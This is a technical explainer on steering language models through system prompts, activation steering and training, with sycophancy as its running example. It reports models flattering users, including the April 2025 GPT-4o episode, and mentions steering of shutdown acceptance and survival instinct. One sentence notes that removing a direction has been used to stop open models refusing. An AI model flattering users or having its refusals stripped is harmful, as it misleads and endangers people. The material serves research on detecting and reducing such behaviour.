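# Steering large language models by activation editing, system prompts and goal-directed dialogue training

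## What are the three ways of steering a language model, and where does each one act?

Steering a large language model means changing its behaviour in a chosen way, such as making it more formal or less likely to flatter. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A developer can steer one by placing instructions before every conversation (a system prompt), changing the numbers the network computes while producing an answer (activation steering), or training it with rewards based on how a whole conversation turns out (goal-directed dialogue training).

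This section uses one example for all three methods. A user tells a chatbot that moss always grows on the north side of trees, so a hiking group that gets lost won't need a map. The claim is false, and a model that agrees could get people hurt. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges during training, includes the moss claim among the 20 prompts it uses to elicit the behaviour.

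### From text to the next token

Software first cuts the user's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The list holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The list at a given layer is the token's activation, and the running total from bottom to top is its residual stream. This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers exchange information by reading from it and writing to it.

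The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the update that layer $\ell$ makes to the stream $h$, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The attention term, Attn, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the tokens before it, then copies in a weighted mix of their information. The other term, MLP (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer), works on each token separately, and researchers often find factual recall there. So when the model is about to reply to the hiker, the activation at the last token can contain information about the topic, the claim, and the user's belief in it.

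The model turns the final layer's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer removes it. Activation steering depends on this.

### Where each method acts

A system prompt changes the model's input and leaves the network unchanged. Its tokens come before the user's, so attention can draw on them at every layer and for every token of the reply. In the moss case, a developer might write that the assistant should correct factual errors even when the user sounds certain. Real prompts contain roughly similar lines. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's published instructions for one of its chat models, describes an assistant that is willing to push back, and that can validate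 the feelings of someone losing touch with reality without validating their false beliefs. Models follow such instructions, though not always, because developers train them to.

A plain instruction may do little to reduce sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), prompts warning the model that a question might contain incorrect information improved results by only 1.6% to 3.6%, while the paper's proposed training method improved them by 31.9% to 46.4%. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites earlier work in which rephrasing the user's assertion as a neutral question worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

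Activation steering intervenes later, while the network is running. The developer picks a layer and adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector $v$, to the residual stream there:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. In the simplest method, $v$ is the model's average activation when it shows a behaviour minus its average activation when it does not. For the hiker, $v$ would point from agreement towards disagreement. The technique belongs to representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as finding how a model represents a concept internally and then using that knowledge to control its behaviour.

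There is fairly direct evidence that activations are a sensible place to intervene. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and ran them through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They then overwrote the activations on the question with those from a version that lacked the suggestion. The model avoided the sycophantic answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single middle layer got only to 65%, so the user's influence evidently travels by more than one route. (This is a swap of whole activations, which requires a clean copy of the question. A steering vector is a much blunter instrument.)

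Training changes a model's weights, and through them every activation the model computes afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the replies a developer wants, which makes such replies more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

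Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the example replies with a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect people's preferences between replies and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score well with the reward model.

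Irpan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on their version of the moss problem. They recorded each model's answer to a plain question, then trained the model to give the same answer when the user pushed a wrong one. Sycophancy fell in all the models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large commercial model. Mytsyk and colleagues used reinforcement learning to cut the rate at which a model flipped its answer under user pressure from 23% to 4% and raise its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. But reinforcement learning can also cause sycophancy, because human raters often prefer an agreeable reply to a correct one, and a reward model fitted to their preferences will score agreement higher.

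Goal-directed dialogue training rewards a model for the outcome of a conversation rather than for each reply. In the moss case, a second language model (a user simulator) would play a hiker who keeps insisting on the claim, and the reward would depend on whether the model was still correcting it at the end. Mytsyk and colleagues reward individual answers, so their result is not evidence for this method, though it is probably the closest available on this example. Most sycophancy tests have used isolated replies or a short run of rebuttals, so long exchanges need separate attention. *SPINE* (2026), a newer test, challenges the model for up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last answer. Dialogue training usually changes the model's weights, although some versions train a small separate planner and leave the model unchanged.

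These methods overlap. A system prompt can only work by changing activations. Irpan and colleagues' second training method adjusts the weights until activations on the biased question match those on the plain one, and Wehner and colleagues count some weight changes as representation engineering. The methods are named for where the developer intervenes, but their effects spread well beyond that point.

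### Access, cost and undoing

Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it, even through a commercial interface that hides everything else. Activation steering requires reading and changing the network's activations while it runs, so in practice only the model's owner or someone who can download its weights can do it. This partly explains why most published steering experiments use small open models. Training requires the weights and enough computing power to update them. Training on whole conversations also requires a user simulator and a way to score the results.

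| Method | Access needed | When the cost falls | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text input only | Little to write; the model processes the extra tokens in every conversation | Delete or edit the text |
| Activation steering | Activations, read and write, while the model runs | Finding the vector and testing strengths beforehand; then one addition per token at the chosen layer | Set the steering strength to zero |
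| Ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, RLHF | Weights, plus example replies or preference data | Almost all during training | Restore the old weights; with LoRA, detach the added matrices |
| Goal-directed dialogue training | Usually weights, plus simulated users and a reward | Almost all during training, with many full conversations to generate | Restore the old weights, or remove the planner |

Prompts and steering vectors differ more in the preparation they need than in the memory they use. A model caches intermediate results for every token in its context, so a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of the cache when the context is 4,096 tokens long. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, puts the equivalent figure for a steering vector at about 0.02%, but argues that the saving is small compared with the memory the whole context needs. A prompt can start from one sentence, whereas Yang, Jiang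 and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, generated 72 pairs of contrasting responses for each concept to build and train interventions for a large comparison.

Vectors are more flexible than prompts. Wehner and colleagues note that a developer can strengthen, weaken or turn off a vector for each request. A prompt has no comparable setting.

The methods differ in how quickly they can be undone, as an episode at OpenAI in April 2025 shows. The company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had become badly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late that night, which they say mitigated much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. Training a corrected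 model would have taken longer than restoring an existing one.

Accounts of the cause differ. Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who blamed the system message the update launched with, and that message did tell the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Three days later, OpenAI published a fuller explanation that mainly blamed training, particularly a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both may have contributed, but the published accounts don't show how much each did.

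Developers still use system prompts to correct the behavior of trained models. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and reports that updating the system prompt largely fixed the problem.

### Judging a method

Efficacy is how far a method produces the intended behaviour. A side effect is any unintended change, whether in fluency, relevance, ability or safety. A flawed model can easily pass a test that measures only efficacy. For example, a model that disagreed with everything would score perfectly on the moss claim, but it would also disagree with a user who said the Earth is round.

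*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports this problem in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, steered with a vector that pointed from agreement to disagreement. Buchan gave the model both sides of each topic in separate conversations, and counted a topic as sycophantic when the model agreed with each of the two contradictory positions more than 60% of the time. Steering cut agreement on those topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with plainly correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% from a similar starting level. Most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs are better, and the model hardly ever accepted falsehoods even before steering, so the 89% doesn't show how well the vector would work on the moss claim. That limitation doesn't affect the drop in agreement with true statements, which a test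 offering only the false side of each factual topic would have missed.

Steering can also cause damage in unexpected places. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracks 67 behaviours on three open models and finds that steering one behaviour commonly changes others, often asymmetrically. For example, steering behaviour A can strengthen B while steering B weakens A.

Yang and colleagues measure a side effect by subtracting the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts, so a positive result means steering hurt performance. The scores come from two kinds of test.

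To evaluate open-ended text, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly each response expressed the target concept, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly), and used the same scale for fluency and for relevance to the user's request. A judge can score thousands of replies cheaply, but the quality of the scores depends on how well it interprets each reply.

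A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Many steering papers use MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and guessing gives about 25%. A drop after steering suggests that the model has lost knowledge or the ability to use it, but an unchanged score doesn't show that its prose still makes sense.

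Irpan and colleagues used MMLU questions to measure both sycophancy and ability. They added a user's wrong suggestion to test for sycophancy and left the questions unchanged to test ability. Training the models on their own answers reduced sycophancy with no loss on the unchanged questions. Training on answers from an older, weaker model gave worse results on both measures for every model, except for one tie on sycophancy. Much of the side effect of fine-tuning can therefore come from the training data, and a developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed part of the difference.

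Some studies combine efficacy and side effects into one score, most commonly the harmonic mean, an average that a single low score drags down. Yang and colleagues apply it to concept expression, relevance and fluency, so a response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A reply that rejects the moss claim in garbled English therefore scores 0. They report knowledge, mathematics and safety separately, so a model can do well on this average and still have become worse at arithmetic.

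## How is a steering vector found and applied?

A steering vector has as many numbers as an activation, so we can picture it as an arrow in the space of all possible activations. The main reason to expect it to change behaviour is the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model represents a concept, such as truth or sentiment, as a direction in that space, and an activation further along that direction expresses the concept more strongly.

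### Why adding a vector could change behaviour

The argument is simplest at the model's last step, where it turns an activation into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as

$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\right)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation for the text $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ is a fixed vector for the token $y$. The expression inside the exponential is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the log-odds between any two tokens by

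$$\alpha\, v^\top\big(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_2)\big)$$

If $v$ points from the vector for "Yes" towards the vector for "No", the model becomes less likely to open its reply to the hiker with "Yes", and doubling the strength doubles the shift in log-odds. Both effects follow from algebra and don't depend on any hypothesis.

Most steering happens in the middle layers, though, with many nonlinear steps left before the output. The hypothesis suggests that adding a vector can work there too. The Lattice paper takes its formal definition from earlier work by Park and colleagues, which requires that adding a positive multiple of a concept's vector make the concept more probable.

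There is decent evidence that researchers can read concepts from activations in this way. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear representations of place and time, and Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the hypothesis into the claim that models store features linearly and the claim that a linear operation can read them back out. Controlling a concept through steering also requires later layers to respond to a change along the direction, which only an intervention can test.

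The hypothesis also requires a few thousand numbers to hold a very large number of concepts. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more fit if they can be slightly off perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that the number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. However, directions that aren't perpendicular interfere with each other, as *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points out. Pushing an activation along one direction also moves it slightly along others, which is one reason to expect side effects.

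The linear representation hypothesis probably isn't true of every concept, since researchers have found features that need more than one dimension. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. This matters because, in the formula for the last step, one could stretch every activation and shrink every token vector to compensate, which would leave all the probabilities unchanged but alter the angles between directions. Whether two concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. In practice, steering needs only the weaker claim, made in the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), that many high-level concepts behave approximately like directions.

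### The early methods

Researchers did arithmetic on representations before they used it to steer language models. They solved analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors, and made image generators draw smiling faces by adding a "smile" direction. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues steered a frozen language model towards chosen sentences, but they had to run a separate optimisation to find each vector.

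*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which finds a steering vector without optimisation. The method needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It pads them to the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. It then multiplies the difference by a strength, typically below 15, and adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt at a chosen position.

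In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, adding a steering vector for weddings at layer 6 produced wedding-related words in more than 90% of completions, against about 2% without steering. The vector already had an effect at the first layer, but layer 6 worked best and later layers worked less well. Steering toward a topic is fairly easy, however, and any two prompts used to make a vector differ in more ways than the intended one.

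*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) started from a gap between the information a model's activations contain and what the model writes. The paper tested LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, 817 questions built around common misconceptions. A classifier using the model's activations was about 40 percentage points better at telling true answers from false ones than the model was at giving true answers.

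Their method works on attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention step that each copy their own information between tokens. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier (a probe) on the output of every head. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They kept the 48 most accurate heads and shifted each one's output $x$ while the model answered:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

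The direction $\theta$ points towards truthful answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. Measuring the shift in standard deviations lets the same $\alpha$ work for heads whose activations differ in scale. Since the shift is constant, a developer can also write it permanently into the model's bias terms (fixed numbers that a layer adds to its output). The edit then requires no extra computation when the model runs, and it becomes hard to distinguish editing activations from editing weights.

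In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe a more general approach to reading and controlling concepts. To study a behaviour such as honesty, they instruct the model to be honest in one run and dishonest in another, record activations at each token of the response, and fit a direction to the differences. Typically 5 to 128 examples are enough. They warn that a direction that works well for reading a concept may be poor for controlling it.

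One weakness of a fixed steering vector is that it shifts the activations the same way for every input. Zou and colleagues also tried contrast vectors, which they computed by running the current input under two opposite prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Contrast vectors steered better but required extra runs for every input. To avoid the extra runs, they trained a LoRA to produce activations close to the steered ones.

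In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) kept the subtraction from Activation Addition but averaged the differences over hundreds of example pairs. This is the most widely used form of the difference-in-means method.

### The difference-in-means recipe, step by step

Finding a steering vector starts with pairs of examples that differ in the target behaviour and as little else as possible. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour. For sycophancy, that is the option that sides with the user. They ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer letter at the end, so the two texts differed by a single token. The letter for the sycophantic answer has to vary from question to question, or the vector will partly encode the difference between the letters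 A and B.

The researcher then records the activation at the answer letter and averages the differences. With $N$ pairs, the vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell} - h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right) = \bar h^{+}_\ell - \bar h^{-}_\ell$$

where $h^+$ comes from the text that shows the behaviour and $h^-$ from its partner. Any single difference contains accidents of wording as well as the behaviour, and over hundreds of pairs the accidents tend to cancel. The calculation took Panickssery and colleagues less than five minutes on one GPU, because it only requires running the model and not training it.

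Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Let the mean be $(3,1)$ for answers that correct the user and $(1,2)$ for answers that agree. The vector from agreement to correction is

$$v = (3,1) - (1,2) = (2,-1)$$

If the message about moss leaves the model at $(1,1)$, steering with a strength of 0.5 gives

$$(1,1) + 0.5\,(2,-1) = (2,\,0.5)$$

The activation's distance from the agreeing mean rises from 1 to about 1.8, and its distance from the correcting mean falls from 2 to about 1.1.

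Researchers have no theory for choosing which layer to edit, so they try them all. In Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations begin to cluster by behaviour about a third of the way up the network, sometimes suddenly from one layer to the next. Steering worked best at around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Much earlier in the network, the model has not yet formed the concept, and an edit much later presumably leaves too few layers to act on it.

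In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searches more carefully. He scans every layer at strengths of $-1$ and $+1$, then tests nine strengths from $-2$ to $2$ at each layer in a nine-layer window around the best one, giving 81 combinations. He chooses the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. Because the best of 81 combinations will look good partly by luck, Raj splits the data. For sycophancy, he builds the vector from 900 questions, chooses the layer on another 300 and tests that choice, without changing it, on a final 300.

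A strength of 2 doesn't mean the same thing everywhere, because both steering vectors and residual streams differ in length between layers. Raj first rescales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length within each layer. He then reports the size of the push relative to $r_\ell$, the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v_\ell \rVert}{r_\ell}$$

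In the two-number example, the push has length 1.12. If $(1,1)$ is a typical activation, $r$ is 1.41 and $\eta$ is $1.12/1.41$, or about 0.79. A push can be too large to be useful. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones made the text worse.

In the last step, as the model generates text, software adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at the chosen layer for every position after the user's prompt, including each new token.

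Panickssery and colleagues built their vector to point towards sycophancy, so subtracting it should make the model less agreeable. When a user proposed eating only dessert, the 7-billion-parameter model praised the idea with the vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. In multiple-choice tests of sycophancy in the 13-billion-parameter model, subtracting the vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60.

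### Other sources of directions

Difference-in-means needs examples sorted into two groups. Some other methods use the same kind of data but fit the direction differently, and others need no labels.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues apply it to differences between paired activations. The standard procedure first subtracts the average, which would remove the average difference they are looking for. For behaviours, they therefore flip the sign of every other difference, so that the points spread out on both sides of zero along the shared direction and the analysis can find it. The sign of the resulting direction is arbitrary, so someone still has to work out which end corresponds to, for example, honesty.

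A linear probe gives a direction too. It predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries,

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(\theta^\top h)$$

and the weights $\theta$ point from one class towards the other. The sigmoid function squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A good probe direction needn't be a good steering direction, however, since the probe can exploit any difference that separates the classes, including a small one that later layers ignore.

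Li and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B, using a TruthfulQA score that multiplies how often answers are true by how often they are informative. The unsteered model scored 30.5%. Steering raised the score to 34.8% along the probe's direction, 42.3% along the difference between the means, and 31.2% along a random direction. They searched for the best strength for each direction separately, so steering more strongly along the probe's direction would not have closed the gap. A second probe, restricted to directions perpendicular to the first, also did better than chance, so the model evidently represents truthfulness in more than one dimension.

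Sparse autoencoders need no labels at the start. Researchers train one, a separate network, to rebuild each activation $h$ from a small number of features out of a dictionary of tens of thousands:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad h \approx W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction $d_j$ for one feature. A developer can steer by adding a multiple of $d_j$, or by clamping the feature to a chosen level $s$:

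$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (s - f_j)\,d_j$$

Adding a vector always shifts the activations by the same amount, whereas clamping a feature to level $s$ changes nothing if the feature is already at that level. Anthropic used clamping in "Golden Gate Claude", a 2024 demonstration in which the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every conversation.

The difficulty is choosing the feature. A language model usually labels each feature from text on which the feature is active, and the label may not match what the feature does when someone turns it up. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, add that the dictionary may not contain the desired concept.

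### Training the intervention

Instead of calculating a direction from activations, a developer can train one to produce the desired text. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the vector. For a request $x$ and a desired response $y^c$, the usual objective is

$$\min_v \; -\sum_t \log p\left(y^c_t \mid x,\, y^c_{<t};\; h \leftarrow h + \alpha v\right)$$

The vector is trained to make each token of the desired response as probable as possible, given the tokens before it. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same objective but trains billions of numbers instead of a few thousand.

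Developers have usually chosen the strength $\alpha$ after finding the direction, which can mean sampling hundreds of responses for every vector. Bao and colleagues train the strength and the direction together. They conclude from an analysis of very wide networks that the two learning rates should be inversely related. The rates still need tuning, but only once for a given layer of a model.

ReFT-r1 comes from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that generates training and test data from written descriptions of concepts. Because the benchmark tests both detecting a concept and steering with it, ReFT-r1 trains a single vector $w$ to do both. It gives each token a detection score, then adds $w$ in proportion to the average of the $k$ highest scores:

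$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i^\top w), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\tfrac{1}{k}\textstyle\sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

The loss is the same as for a plain trained vector, plus a penalty on all scores outside the top $k$. The penalty keeps the detector's scores low on tokens unrelated to the concept.

A desired response on its own doesn't show the vector what to avoid. Preference training adds an ordinary response $y$ to the same request and rewards the gap between the two. An earlier method, BiPO, measured each probability against the unsteered model's, which keeps the steered model close to its normal behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that this is the wrong constraint, since steering often aims at text that the model would hardly ever write. (Their example is an answer to a programming question that mentions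 the Golden Gate Bridge.) Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering or RePS, drops the comparison and maximises

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p_v(y^c \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y \mid x)$$

where $p_v$ is the probability with the vector added and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model considers the desired response unlikely, so training works harder on those cases. A matching term $\Delta^{-}$ reverses the preference when the intervention removes the direction instead of adding it. One vector therefore learns both to introduce a concept and to suppress it. Wu and colleagues also vary the strength at random during training, which they found makes training noticeably more stable.

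All these methods need fresh data for every new concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network to generate the vectors. This network takes a steering instruction $s$, such as a request to use C++ syntax, along with the user's prompt $x$, and outputs a vector $\Delta_s^x$, which the software adds to the residual stream. It is again trained to make the desired response probable, using about 16,000 instructions with 72 prompts each. In the best version, the second network also receives the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, so the same instruction produces different vectors for different requests. The method works on instructions that were not in the training data, and multiplying that data by a fixed factor improved those results by a roughly constant amount each time.

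FLAS, short for Flow-based Activation Steering, also works from a written description but replaces the single push with several small ones. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network $u$ that looks at the current activation, the time $t$ and the description $c$, and gives a direction to move in. The activation takes $N$ steps, three by default:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,u\!\left(h_k,\, \tfrac{kT}{N},\, c\right)$$

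The total time $T$ sets the steering strength. If $u$ always returned the same vector, the steps would add up to plain addition with $\alpha = T$. Because the network takes the updated activation as input at each step, the path can bend and can differ from token to token. The loss combines the probability of the desired response with a small penalty when different concepts produce similar directions. Training varies $T$ at random so that developers can adjust it later.

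Jin and colleagues found that the paths curve. Cutting the steps from three to one lowered their combined score for concept expression, relevance and fluency from 1.02 to 0.84 out of 2. They conclude that the standard picture of activation space may be incomplete. That seems fair, but the result doesn't show that models store concepts along curves. On Gemma 2 2B, their network has 97.6 million trainable parameters, compared with about 2,300 in a steering vector, and it learns whatever displacement improves the output. A concept could lie along a straight line and still be easier to reach by a curved path, if the curve avoids disturbing something else.

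### Adding, removing, rotating and gating

Once a developer has a direction $v$, they can add it to the activation, remove it, or rotate the activation relative to it. Removal deletes the part of the activation along $v$. Rotation turns the activation towards or away from $v$ without changing its length. The table shows each operation applied to the activation $(1,1)$ with $v = (2,-1)$.

| Operation | Formula | Result | Length (1.41 before) |
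|---|---|---|---|
| Add, at strength 0.5 | $h + \alpha v$ | $(2,\ 0.5)$ | 2.06 |
| Remove | $h - \dfrac{h^\top v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$ | $(0.6,\ 1.2)$ | 1.34 |
| Rotate by 31 degrees towards $v$ | turn $h$, keep $\lVert h\rVert$ | $(1.37,\ 0.34)$ | 1.41 |

Removal leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged, has no strength to tune and can't overshoot. If agreement were a direction, removing it would take away the tendency to agree with the hiker but wouldn't push the model to object. Researchers have used removal to stop open models from refusing requests.

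Rotation does not change the activation's length. Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that many current models rescale activations to a standard size before each attention and MLP step, so those steps respond only to direction. The addition and the rotation in the table would therefore have the same effect on the next step. But addition leaves extra length in the residual stream, so whatever later layers add has proportionally less effect. Rotation avoids this. A given angle also means the same at every layer, whereas the right strength for addition depends on the length of the activations, which grows steeply from layer to layer.

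In a real model, Vu and Nguyen rotate activations within a fixed plane that contains the target direction and leave all other dimensions unchanged. This protects unrelated concepts only to the extent that they lie outside the plane.

Gating applies an edit only where some condition holds, to protect inputs and tokens that don't need steering. The adaptive version of Vu and Nguyen's method rotates only activations that already point towards the target behaviour. When RePS suppresses a concept, it removes the concept's direction only from activations with a positive component along it. In Buchan's test, the steered model began to disagree with true statements as well as sycophantic ones. A gate might have helped if the model's activations distinguish the two cases.

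A developer can also edit only some of an activation's dimensions, which should avoid changing those that are irrelevant or harmful to the task. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) edit at most 100 dimensions, choosing those that are consistently higher (or lower) in good responses than in bad ones. They multiply each by a factor instead of adding a constant, so small values get small changes. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, steering a single dimension raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, while the better of two methods that steer whole heads reached 73.7%. That dimension was the best of about 32 they tried, so its lead may be partly luck.

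The choice of which tokens to edit also matters. Many methods add the vector to every token, including those the model generates, which may make the writing worse. To avoid this, Bao and colleagues edit only a few tokens of the prompt. The edit still affects the reply because attention uses the prompt's cached results to produce each new token. The effect has to last for the whole response, and they found that it can last in contexts of about 1,000 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

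## How reliable is activation steering, and what does it damage?

Activation steering usually moves a model's average behaviour in the intended direction and carries over to new questions. It is less reliable on individual inputs, and it often changes abilities and behaviours that the developer wanted to leave alone. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and steering can look better on multiple choice than in ordinary text.

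### Steering within a limit on lost ability

Developers who choose a steering strength only for its effect on the target behaviour will tend to set it too high. Raj therefore limits how much ability the model may lose and looks for the largest effect within that limit. He tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction or shutdown, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AI systems. He computed every steering vector with the difference-in-means method.

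Raj picks the layer using behaviour alone. At that layer, he tries each strength $\alpha$ and measures the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). Each change is an estimate from about 1,500 questions, so he takes the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, $L_k$ for benchmark $k$. A strength fits within a budget $\varepsilon$ if even the worst benchmark does:

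$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Among the strengths that stay within the budget, he picks the one with the largest effect on behaviour, or zero if none helps. He then freezes the layer and strength and tests them on behaviour and benchmark questions he had set aside. A setting passes if the behaviour still clearly shifts in the intended direction and all three benchmarks stay within the budget, and he does not retry a setting that fails.

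With four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more of the behaviour or less), there are 56 cases for each budget.

| Budget for lost accuracy | Cases where Raj found a strength to test, of 56 | Passed both held-out tests | Share of tested settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The 37.5% in the first row is too favorable because it leaves out the 32 cases in which no setting fitted the budget. When those cases are included, only 16% ended with a usable setting.

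The behavioural effect was rarely the problem. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still shifted the behaviour on new questions. Over all 109 distinct settings, the gains during selection and the gains on the held-out questions had a rank correlation of 0.945, and the average gain barely moved, from 0.125 to 0.124. (The gain is the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, so steering typically bought about 12 percentage points.)

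Some of the failures under the 1-point budget are probably due to statistical noise. Suppose steering changed 90 of 1,500 answers, 45 for the better and 45 for the worse. The model would have lost no accuracy, but the setting would still fail because the lower bound on the change in accuracy would be more than a point below zero. Raj acknowledges that the strictest budget is sensitive to this kind of noise. Since raising the budget from 3 points to 5 adds few passing settings, 3 points looks like a sensible budget for these models, though results vary, with 12 of 14 settings passing on Qwen2.5 and 8 of 14 on Mistral.

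Perhaps any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Raj checked this with three sets of control directions:

- random vectors of the same length as the real one
- vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled
- random vectors tuned to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did

All three had average gains near zero, so the learned direction matters. The shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat, with the real vector exceeding the top of their range in only 72.5% of settings. However, shuffled vectors usually still contain some of the real direction, because random labels rarely balance out exactly. This remainder can point the same way as the real vector or the opposite way, and rescaling to full length magnifies it.

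### Losses outside the protected tests

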